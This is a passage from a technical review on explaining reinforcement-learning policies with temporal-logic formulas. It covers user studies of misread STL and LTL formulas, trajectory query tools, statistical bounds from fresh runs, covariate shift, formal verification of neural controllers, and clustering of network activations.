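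Sometimes the records do not show which policy produced which trace. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that grouping traces by policy is different from grouping them by similarity, because similar traces can come from different policies. Several groupings may also be equally valid. If each policy always takes the same action in a given state, two traces with different actions in a shared state must come from different policies, but two traces with no state in common could come from the same policy or from different ones.

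Mone and colleagues found the difference between the two hopping policies by watching videos. A formula search could find it instead, with one policy as the positive example and the other as the negative example. But the hopping robot moves in a continuous simulation, so PriTL would first need a finite model of it.

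## Whether people can read the formulas

The methods described so far favour short formulas because their designers expect people to understand them more easily. Yuasa and colleagues based a conciseness score on this expectation, but they did not test it on readers, and neither did most of the field. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret the formulas. Only three of these cited social-science research in support, and in none did anyone but the paper's own authors interpret a formula.

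"Understanding" a formula can mean reading it correctly, so that one can tell which traces satisfy it, or being able to predict what the policy will do in a given situation. A reader of the drone's formula (F glide) → (G glide) may know that the drone either glides throughout or never glides, but not know which it will do on the next flight. None of the studies below gave people a formula fitted to a policy's runs and asked them what the policy would do next. Most tested whether people could read a formula or reason about what it permits.

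### Judging everything a formula permits

Siu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 62 adults. They recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field of mathematical specification and checking to which temporal logic belongs. Participants saw maps of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL formula that the blue team's plan had to satisfy. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. The participants had to choose one of three answers:

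- The formula is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Judging whether a formula is valid takes more than reading it, because a person has to check that every plan satisfying it wins. Suppose the formula is F[0,10](flag) and F[0,20](home). A plan that reaches the flag within 10 steps and returns home within 20 satisfies it and wins. But if blue starts at home, "home" is already true at step 0, so a plan that reaches the flag within 10 steps and stays there also satisfies the formula, and it loses. The formula is therefore invalid, but a person who stops after finding one winning plan will judge it valid.

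Each participant judged 30 cases from a set of 60. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the 60 formulas were valid.

Participants did lean towards that answer. They were right more often than wrong about valid formulas, but the reverse was true for formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for a single winning plan. Accepting a formula that allows a loss is the more dangerous mistake, because a person who checks a robot's rules this way will approve rules that permit an accident.

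Participants saw the formulas in their raw form, as indented text with English words in place of the symbols, and as decision trees. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, and the paper gives no separate figure for each. Afterwards, participants tended to prefer the text. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect on accuracy, though participants made slightly more mistakes on longer and more deeply nested formulas. The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence against the preference for short formulas, because even the shortest formula tested had 17 symbols, more than the pusher's formulas had.

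Participants who were more familiar with formal methods did a little better. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, where 1 would mean that the more familiar person always scored higher. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

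The same team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory then tried to help people do better. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Participants judged ten formulas as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. A control group answered without any extra steps. Two other groups first had to draw paths that satisfied the formula: three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that violated the formula.

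| Group | Accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, but drawing the paths nearly doubled the time people took. These figures leave out eight people who gave up on the task and four who did it while thinking aloud. The accuracy is higher than the 45% in the earlier experiment, but that experiment offered three answers instead of two, so the figures are hard to compare.

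The paths people drew help distinguish errors in reading a formula from errors in reasoning about it. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the formula they were supposed to satisfy, which is a reading error. Some were one step late, and others ignored part of the formula. But when a formula was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They had read the formula well enough to follow it but missed the losing path it allowed. Some of those who answered correctly had found a losing path that the formula did not permit, so they were right for the wrong reason.

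One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and looking for a way to let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having a program use robustness to find paths that only just satisfy the formula.

### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) catalogued common patterns in how people misread LTL formulas in *Little Tricky Logic*. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither he nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed. In the first of four survey rounds, 90 students wrote questions for one another, and the answers showed which formulas were difficult. In the later rounds, the most revealing questions went to other students and to researchers who had used LTL before.

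The table gives the share of wrong answers for three tasks. The figures for checking a trace count only answers that showed a catalogued misreading, so they may leave out a few other errors.

| Participants | Checking a trace against a formula | Translating a formula into English | Translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
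| 11 students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |

All three tasks concern the meaning of formulas, and none involves predicting a policy. People did best when they could look at a single trace. The formulas were tiny, with one to three coloured lights as predicates, but researchers still mistranslated about one in seven into English.

**"Until"** was the most common source of trouble. Take the formula "red U blue", where each predicate means that a light of that colour is on. It requires blue to come on eventually, and it allows red to stay on afterwards. Some people drop the requirement and think that red may simply stay on for ever. Greenman and colleagues call this the weak "until", and half of the 57 students showed it. Others add a requirement and think that red must go off when blue comes on. The two misreadings lead to different verdicts:

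| Trace | Correct verdict | Weak "until" | Red must go off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at every step, blue never | false | true | false |
| Red at every step, blue from step 2 | true | true | false |
| Red at steps 0 and 1, then only blue | true | true | true |

One survey question asked for a translation of "(red U blue) and G red". The formula means that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. With the weak "until" it would mean only that red is always on, and with the stricter misreading no trace could satisfy it.

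The "eventually" operator, F, causes a subtler mistake. When asked to write that the red light is on at exactly one step, some participants wrote F(red and X G(not red)), which means that at some step red is on and at every later step it is off. This formula is also true when red is on at both step 1 and step 3, as long as it stays off after step 3. The participants apparently assumed that F refers to the first step at which red is on. A correct formula is (not red) U (red and X G(not red)). Twelve of the 57 students and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

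The mistake matters for learned formulas because the condition-action template in the StarCraft II study has the same form. Readers can easily misread "at some step Banshees are present, and from the next step they attack" as "once Banshees appear, they attack". The formula would also be true of a player whose Banshees sat idle for 100 steps and then attacked.

People also read formulas as if they contained an "always" that isn't there. "Red → X X X red" applies only to the first step, so it means that if red is on at step 0, it is on at step 3. Several researchers took it to apply whenever red is on.

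People were also biased towards "yes" in this simpler task. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about single traces and found that, in one of the three rounds, people were not significantly more often right than wrong about traces that violate the formula.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) extended the work to finite traces, which recorded runs produce. Practice aimed at the specific errors in the catalogue may help, and *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor based on it.

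### Formulas in English

The capture-the-flag experiment included a text format that went partway toward turning formulas into sentences. It replaced each symbol with words but kept the formula's structure. People liked this format, but it did not make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem.

Naming operators with English words can also introduce errors. In the second survey round, students used a notation in which "after" stood for the operator X, so "after red" meant that red is on at the next step. Some wrote "red after (not red)", as in ordinary English, and the software accepted this as a formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for the fourth round.

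Research on Z, an older specification language, supports the same conclusion. According to Siu and colleagues, Rick Vinter's experiments in the 1990s found that trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned familiar things. Hurley and colleagues cite this work as their reason for not translating their formulas into English.

A freer paraphrase, such as "the robot taps the ball and then stops it", would be easier to follow than an indented list of conditions. But someone has to write it, and the researchers in the survey got 15% of such translations wrong. The designers of the pusher's search algorithm also misdescribed some of their own formulas when paraphrasing them, and a reader who sees only the paraphrase can't detect such errors.

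### Formulas in layers

Another remedy keeps the logic and breaks a long formula into named parts. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, proposed this for robots that move objects. Suppose a robot has to move item *a* first and then items *b* and *c* in either order. With "pick" and "place" as predicates for each item, the ordinary formula is

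F(pick a and F(place a and F(pick b and F place b) and F(pick c and F place c))).

The layered version has one formula for the order and one for each item:

- Top layer: F(move a and F move b and F move c)
- Bottom layer: "move a" is F(pick a and F place a), and likewise for *b* and *c*.

The layered version needs its own rules of interpretation. Inserting the bottom formulas directly into the top one would produce a formula that accepts any order, because "F(pick a and F place a)" is already true at step 0 if the robot moves *a* at any time in the run, and the same holds for the other two items. Luo and Liu therefore count "move a" as true only at the step where the robot completes the move.

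Luo and Liu tested the idea in an online survey of 25 people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. After an introduction to LTL, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about a robot arm that sorts blocks. In each, they chose which of four English instructions matched a formula, which was either ordinary or layered. The researchers excluded five people with low scores, which left 20.

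| | Ordinary formulas | Layered formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| Average time per question | 78.3 seconds | 47.1 seconds |

In a separate part of the survey, participants saw an instruction with both kinds of formula and chose the one they found easier to understand. They chose the layered formula in 72.9% of cases. More people chose the ordinary formula for only one task, which had just two simple ordering constraints.

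This improvement is larger than that from any other change of format, but the figures probably overstate how well people read both kinds of formula, because the exclusions depended on the same questions that measured the result. If the five excluded people had guessed, the scores for all 25 would be 57% and 74%, which is still a considerable gap. The paired formulas were also not equivalent, as Luo and Liu acknowledge, and this is a more serious problem. Some of the ordinary formulas may have been harder because they expressed the order less directly. For one task, the ordinary formula needed a string of separate "until" conditions to keep the blocks in order.

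The study tested only reading, and only by whether people could pick the right instruction from four. It is also unclear how much the method would help with learned formulas. The pusher's formulas have nothing to divide, and a long learned formula has no named parts, so someone would have to recognise that a particular group of predicates means "moving item *a*".

### Asking to see what the policy does

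The remaining remedies show people traces, which people are better at judging than formulas. Roy and Huang's method asks a teacher to label the traces, but the teacher in their tests was simulated, so the tests don't show how often a person would give the wrong label. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes the STL Debugger, which generates examples for a formula the user has written so that the user can check whether it means what they intended. The paper's authors, who are logicians, found that it helped them too, but they report no experiment with other people.

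Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, turned the usual procedure around. Instead of giving people a formula that describes a policy, their program lets people describe a behaviour and then plays video clips in which the policy shows it. One version covers a car on a simulated four-lane highway. The user chooses from drop-down menus how the clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car, end in lane 4, and stay behind some car the whole time. The program translates this into

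(lane 1 and behind) and X(behind U lane 4).

It then searches a library of recorded runs:

1. It converts the query into an automaton that reads a run step by step and stops as soon as some stretch ending at the current step satisfies the query. This step is the end of the clip.
2. A reversed automaton reads backwards from there until it finds where the clip can start.
3. The program saves the clip and continues from the next step.

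The search itself took about 0.2 seconds on average. The menus allow 30,000 different queries for the highway. Amitai and colleagues had first let people type their questions freely, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", about a frog in another game, were too vague to translate.

Their first study tested whether people without training in logic could read and understand the queries, which appeared as menu entries and never as formulas. They recruited 40 people online and excluded two who had rushed. After a tutorial of about ten minutes, participants answered six questions, each with four possible answers, in which they matched queries to clips or to English descriptions. About 90% of participants were right on four of the questions, and they did better than chance on the other two. Most wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition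 on the middle of the clip. That condition is the part of the query that most needs temporal logic, so the menus had not removed the difficulty entirely.

The second study comes closest to testing whether people understood a policy. Amitai and colleagues built a faulty driver from two trained policies. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to find what triggered the change. Eight used the query program, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier program that selects clips of important moments without user input. Everyone first watched two clips of the fault and proposed possible triggers, then used their program to test them. An answer scored 3 points for exactly the right trigger, 2 if the right trigger was one of several, 1 if partly right and 0 otherwise.

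| | Query program | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after two clips | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger in the end | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

The groups are too small for the final scores to support firm conclusions, and the groups already differed before anyone had tested a hypothesis. The scoring also put the HIGHLIGHTS group at a disadvantage. Three of its members had earned 2 points for naming the right trigger among others, but the final answer had to be a single trigger, so their scores could only rise to 3 or fall below 2.

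The participants' behavior is more informative than their scores. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users identified the right trigger but then replaced it with a vaguer one, and members of this group complained that they could not get the clips they needed to test their ideas. In the other group, a student who suspected that lane 2 mattered could ask for clips with the car in lane 2, and then for clips with it above another car in a different lane. Six of the eight people in this group revised their first hypotheses, and four of them improved their scores.

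A query could isolate the fault because both parts of its trigger were in the program's menus. If the fault had depended on speed, no query could have isolated it, because the menus did not include speed. Participants in the first study had asked for speed, among other things. The choice of predicates limits both what a person can ask and what a fitted formula can express.

Query results can also mislead people about how often something happens. One student asked for clips that started with the suspected trigger and ended in lane 1, hoping to see whether the car would get there or crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that the program returns only clips that match the whole query, so every car in them reaches lane 1, however many others failed. To find out what the policy does in a situation, the user has to specify the start of the clip and leave the end open.

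## Whether a formula about recorded runs holds of the policy itself

Even a perfectly understood formula describes only the recorded runs, but anyone who relies on the policy also wants to know how it will behave in future runs. Researchers can test whether the formula holds more widely by making new runs, and for small enough systems they can prove whether it holds for every run. They can also examine the network's internal values for evidence of how the policy produces the behaviour.

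### Testing a formula on fresh runs

Suppose an engineer fits the formula G(low → F pad) to some recorded flights. It means that whenever the drone's battery is low, the drone is over its pad then or later. The engineer records 225 new flights, and all of them satisfy the formula. If the policy violates it in a share p of flights, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^225:

| True violation rate | Probability of 225 flights without a violation |
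|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 1.32% | 5% |
| 2% | 1% |

A violation rate above 1.32% would produce this record less than 5% of the time, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.3%. The 95% describes the procedure, which for any policy gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time.

This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also allows for violations. One violation in the 225 flights would raise the bound to 2.1%. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Clopper–Pearson for yes-or-no outcomes because it is valid at any sample size. The more familiar normal approximation estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, so it would give a bound of exactly 0% for a record without violations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026), using a slightly stricter convention than the drone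 example, calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. The engineer would need nearly 3,000 flights without a violation to bring the drone's bound down to 0.1%.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply the bound to policies that a vendor delivers as a sealed program or an online service. They count a run as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, but a formula violation could be counted in the same way. The calculation requires independent runs, so they reset the simulator completely and draw a new starting state and new noise for each one. *Physical AI* warns that trials on a physical robot may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. If the 225 flights came from nine sessions of 25, and all flights in a session always had the same outcome, the engineer would have only nine independent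 observations and a bound of 28%.

The bound is also an average over the starting conditions. Suppose the drone never gets back to its pad in a crosswind, and one flight in 100 has both a crosswind and a low battery. The violation rate is then 1%, and the policy has a 10% chance of passing the test without a violation.

### Separate traces for choosing and testing

The calculation fails if the engineer chose the formula because it fits those same 225 flights. Suppose the engineer searches through 1,000 formulas, each of which the policy violates in 2% of its flights. Each formula has about a 1.1% chance of fitting all 225 flights, so on average 11 will. The search returns one of these, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the policy violates it in fewer than 1.3% of flights.

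Fresh traces avoid the problem. If none are available, the engineer can divide the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates, provided the list was fixed in advance. With 1,000 candidates the bound rises from 1.3% to 4.3%, and with the roughly 113,000 formulas in the StarCraft II study it would be 6.3%.

The drone formulas are true of all 10,000 recorded flights. Assuming the flights are independent, the bound on how often the formulas fail would be under 0.2% even if the search had chosen from five million candidates. The formulas are therefore probably true of nearly all further flights under the same conditions. The misclassification rates that Gaglione and colleagues report for the pusher are less reliable, because they come from the same 300 traces that the search used to choose the formulas.

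Testing a formula for a single strategy also requires a rule that assigns each new run to a strategy without using the formula. K-means provides one, because a new run can be assigned to the cluster with the nearest centre, but the hierarchical clustering in the StarCraft II study does not. About 23 of the expert's games that Sequeira and colleagues held back would belong to the air-attack group. If all 23 satisfied the formula about Banshees attacking the command centre, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 12%. That would be weak evidence, but better than satisfaction rates from the games used to select the formula.

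### Runs in which the rule never applied

A flight whose battery never runs low satisfies G(low → F pad) automatically. If the battery ran low in only 30 of the 225 flights, the other 195 provide no evidence about what the drone does with a low battery. If all 30 low-battery flights satisfied the formula, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for such flights is 9.5%.

Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, devised a way to find such cases. Given a complete trace and an LTL rule, their program assigns the rule a status at every time step. Their examples involve a robot that collects samples:

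| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The rule applies and still constrains the run | "Headlight always on at night", during the night |
| Satisfied | The run fulfils the rule at this step | "Eventually deposit the sample", at the moment of the deposit |
| Inactive | The run has already fulfilled the rule, or nothing has triggered it | "If it rains, stop", in dry weather |
| Violated | The trace breaks the rule | "Battery always above 10%", if the battery runs flat |

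A violated rule counts as violated at every step, including those before the battery ran flat, because the verdict depends on the whole trace. To find where a run went wrong, the user has to query the rule's parts or start the evaluation at a later step.

Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, studied a policy that learns to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. They saved the policy at each training iteration and ran each version 100 times. For the rule G(key → F open door), they examined 25 runs of the version from iteration 20. In 20 runs the agent took the key but never opened the door, in four it never reached the key, and in one it took the key and then opened the door. The rule therefore holds in five runs (20%), but in four of them only because the agent never reached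 the key. By iteration 40, the agent opened the door after taking the key in 11 of 25 runs, taking at most ten steps in seven of those.

At iteration 32, the agent seemed, on average, to reach the chest earlier than it opened the door, although the chest is behind the door. The diagnostics also showed that the average looked this way because only two of the 100 runs had reached the chest, both fairly early, while most of the runs that opened the door did so later.

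In a second test, the program answered questions about single moments in a 3,400-step run of a Minecraft agent, taking about 2.5 seconds per question. At step 600 it reported that the rule "no stone pickaxe until the player has cobblestone and a stick" was still active because the player had no cobblestone. Four of the five rules in this test, including this one, are game mechanics, so any player would satisfy them. Brindise and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete traces, so it can't yet be used live, and that its practical value to users is untested.

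### When the conditions change

A bound from fresh runs holds only under the conditions of those runs. Suppose crosswinds affect 1% of the test flights but 30% of the flights after the drone moves to the coast. If the policy violates the formula on every flight with crosswinds and on no other, its violation rate rises from 1% to 30%.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity that the error rate under new conditions equals the average error under the old ones when each trace is weighted by how many times as likely it has become. If no trace has become more than 30 times as likely, the violation rate can rise at most 30-fold, so the drone's bound of 1.3% becomes about 40%. If the new conditions include crosswinds and the test flights had none, no finite weight can correct for their absence, and the test flights give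 no bound.

Wang and colleagues study a formula that sorts traces into two classes. An earlier method, in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li and Wang, 2025), calibrates such a formula on labelled traces held back from training. For each new trace, it gives a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds only if the new traces come from the same source as the calibration traces. Wang and colleagues relax this requirement by using a small sample of traces from the new conditions. They weight traces by comparing how densely the old and new samples surround each one, and they limit the weights to a fixed range. The weights are approximate, and the method also assumes that the correct label for any given trace stays the same under the new conditions.

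Where new runs are easy to produce, testing under the new conditions is simpler. GS and colleagues add noise to the policy's observations and actions, and calculate a separate bound for each combination of noise levels. They consider the policy safe to use at the combinations with an acceptable bound. A ten-by-ten grid of noise levels with 225 runs each would take 22,500 runs, and on average up to five of the 100 bounds would be too low. Even running the same network at a different control rate changes the system under test, according to *Physical AI*.

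### Proving that a policy satisfies a formula

Formal verification aims to show that every run from a given set of starting states satisfies a formula. A proof would therefore cover the rare crosswind that 225 random flights can miss, as long as the model of the drone includes wind. PriTL's exact probabilities came from a related technique. Manganaris and colleagues divide the methods for neural-network controllers into three main families:

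| Method | Properties it can prove | Main limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction, which replaces continuous states with a finite number of cells | General temporal properties, including LTL formulas | The cells must represent the machine faithfully, and their number grows explosively |
| Reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach | Mostly "reach this region and avoid that one" | Most versions need an accurate model of the machine |
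| Certificate functions, which assign each state a number that must obey certain conditions | Staying in a safe region, or settling into a stable state | A learned function may break the conditions at states outside its training data |

The systems in these proofs are small. One early study verified a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, assuming linear dynamics. Researchers have demonstrated the main kind of reachability analysis mostly on simple simulated vehicles. Many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks with a simple layered structure. Large modern robot policies often use transformers or diffusion models, and Manganaris and colleagues describe only initial efforts to verify those.

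A small example shows why even a true property can be hard to prove. A robot starts between 1 and 2 metres from a wall, and at each step its policy moves it half the remaining distance towards the wall. It never hits the wall. A crude reachability calculation works with ranges:

1. From a distance of 1 to 2 metres, the policy moves the robot by 0.5 to 1 metre.
2. Subtracting the largest move from the smallest distance, and the smallest move from the largest distance, gives a new distance of 0 to 1.5 metres. The true range is 0.5 to 1 metre.
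3. The next move is then 0 to 0.75 metres, and the new distance is −0.75 to 1.5 metres.

The calculation now includes a collision because it no longer reflects that the robot makes large moves only when it is far from the wall. The range would prove safety if it excluded the wall, but because it doesn't, it leaves open whether the robot can collide. Newer tools approximate the network by a polynomial, which preserves more of the relationship between the robot's distance from the wall and the size of its move.

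### Learned formulas as properties to prove

A formula learned from traces could serve as the property to verify. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues that handles STL formulas by constructing a second network, which takes a starting state and outputs the robustness of the resulting trace. Standard verification tools then check whether any permitted starting state gives a negative value. A formula such as the pusher's G[1,4)(x > 0.266) has the right form for this method. But verifying it would also require an accurate model of the arm, the ball and the wall, and if the pusher plans its moves, the verification would have to cover the planner too.

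A strategy's formula is usually false of the policy as a whole, because the policy also uses other strategies. One could instead prove a conditional claim, such as that the StarCraft II expert attacks directly from every starting position with an open centre lane and an undefended command centre. The learning algorithm would then have to find the condition as well as the behaviour. According to Manganaris and colleagues, current methods of extracting specifications mostly learn unconditional formulas from complete traces. A formula that holds in 78% of a group's games may describe the group well, but it is also false as a universal claim.

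The drone's formulas are better candidates for proof because they are true of every recorded flight. Proving that a low battery stays low would need only a model of the battery. Proving that gliding flights always glide would be more informative, since it would rule out mixed flights from any permitted start. However, a learned formula describes what the policy does, including its faults, so proving that a drone always glides would not show that gliding is the right behavior.

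Searching for a run that violates the formula, known as falsification, is often more practical than proving that no such run exists, because it needs fewer assumptions about the network and the machine. A program can, for instance, try starting states with progressively lower robustness. A violating run refutes the learned formula and can be added to the data for the next search, but failing to find one does not prove that the formula holds. A learned formula can also serve as a run-time monitor, which checks the policy while it operates and stops it when it departs from its usual behaviour.

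### Grouping runs by the network's internal values

None of these tests can show how the network produces the behaviour. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) examines the internals of a network trained on Mountain Car, a standard control task. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. If it lacks the energy to get there directly, it first has to roll up the left-hand hill to gain speed. The policy receives the car's position and velocity and outputs how hard to accelerate and in which direction. Each step subtracts one point from the score and reaching the goal adds 100, so a higher score means a faster run.

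They analysed the policy as follows:

1. They ran it from 100 starting states, spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities.
2. At every step they recorded the outputs of the 64 units in the network's second-to-last layer. These outputs are called activations, and the last layer computes the action from them.
3. They compressed the 64 numbers to 13 with a method that tries to keep similar points close together. They chose 13 because a simpler method could capture 99.9% of the variation with that many.
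4. They cut each run into segments at points where its path changed rapidly, and grouped segments that lay close together and pointed in similar directions.
5. They plotted the groups by position and velocity, and used their knowledge of the task to interpret some of them.

Because the method groups segments, a single run can pass through several groups, whereas the StarCraft II study assigned each whole game to one. The method produced 42 groups with the compression and 17 without it. Some of the 17 mixed obviously different behaviours. In one, the car sometimes accelerated in the direction it was moving and sometimes against it.

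Remman and Lekkas concentrated on the states in which the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly, and discussed four runs, T1 to T4. T2 and T4 begin in a group that they interpreted as accelerating to the right to climb the hill. But T4 soon moves into another group, accelerates to the left and rolls back. T1 and T3 begin in a group that they interpreted as switching the direction of acceleration. T1 then goes straight to the goal, while T3 first climbs the left-hand hill. They suspected that the policy had misunderstood the task at the starts of T4 and T1, and tested this by overriding its first actions:

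| Run | Starting position and velocity | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | −0.35, 0.028 | Full acceleration to the left for one step | 17 → 22 |
| T1 | −0.7, 0 | Full acceleration to the right for three steps | 37 → 41 |

The car reached the goal five steps sooner in the first case and four steps sooner in the second, so the policy's choices at these two starting states were not the best available. Showing that its choices were poor throughout the surrounding regions would take tests from many more starting states.

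The test also reveals little about mechanism, because the researchers changed the car's actions and left the activations alone. Anyone who had noticed the detour in T4 could have tried the same change without looking inside the network. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that, in such a simple environment, knowledge of the task alone could have revealed the faults. They did not compare their groups with groups based on position, velocity and action, so it is unclear what the activations added.

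Still, activations can provide evidence that traces cannot. Two networks that drive the car identically would get the same formula, but their activations might group the same states differently. The groups are therefore evidence of which situations a particular network represents in similar ways. They don't show whether the network uses that similarity to choose an action, because two patterns can differ widely in units that have almost no effect on the last layer's output. Testing this would require altering the part of the activations that distinguishes two groups, leaving the car's state unchanged, and checking whether the action changes as the interpretation predicts. Replacing all 64 values would not be informative, since the last layer would compute the action for the new values.

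The group descriptions are also less precise than a formula. "Accelerating to the right to climb the hill" does not specify which runs would contradict it. When T4 rolled back, the researchers concluded that the policy was at fault, but the grouping or their interpretation could equally have been wrong. If they had written the description as "right U goal", meaning that the car accelerates to the right until it reaches the goal, T4 would have refuted it as a claim about every run that starts in the group. They could then have restricted the claim to certain positions and velocities and tested it from new starting states.
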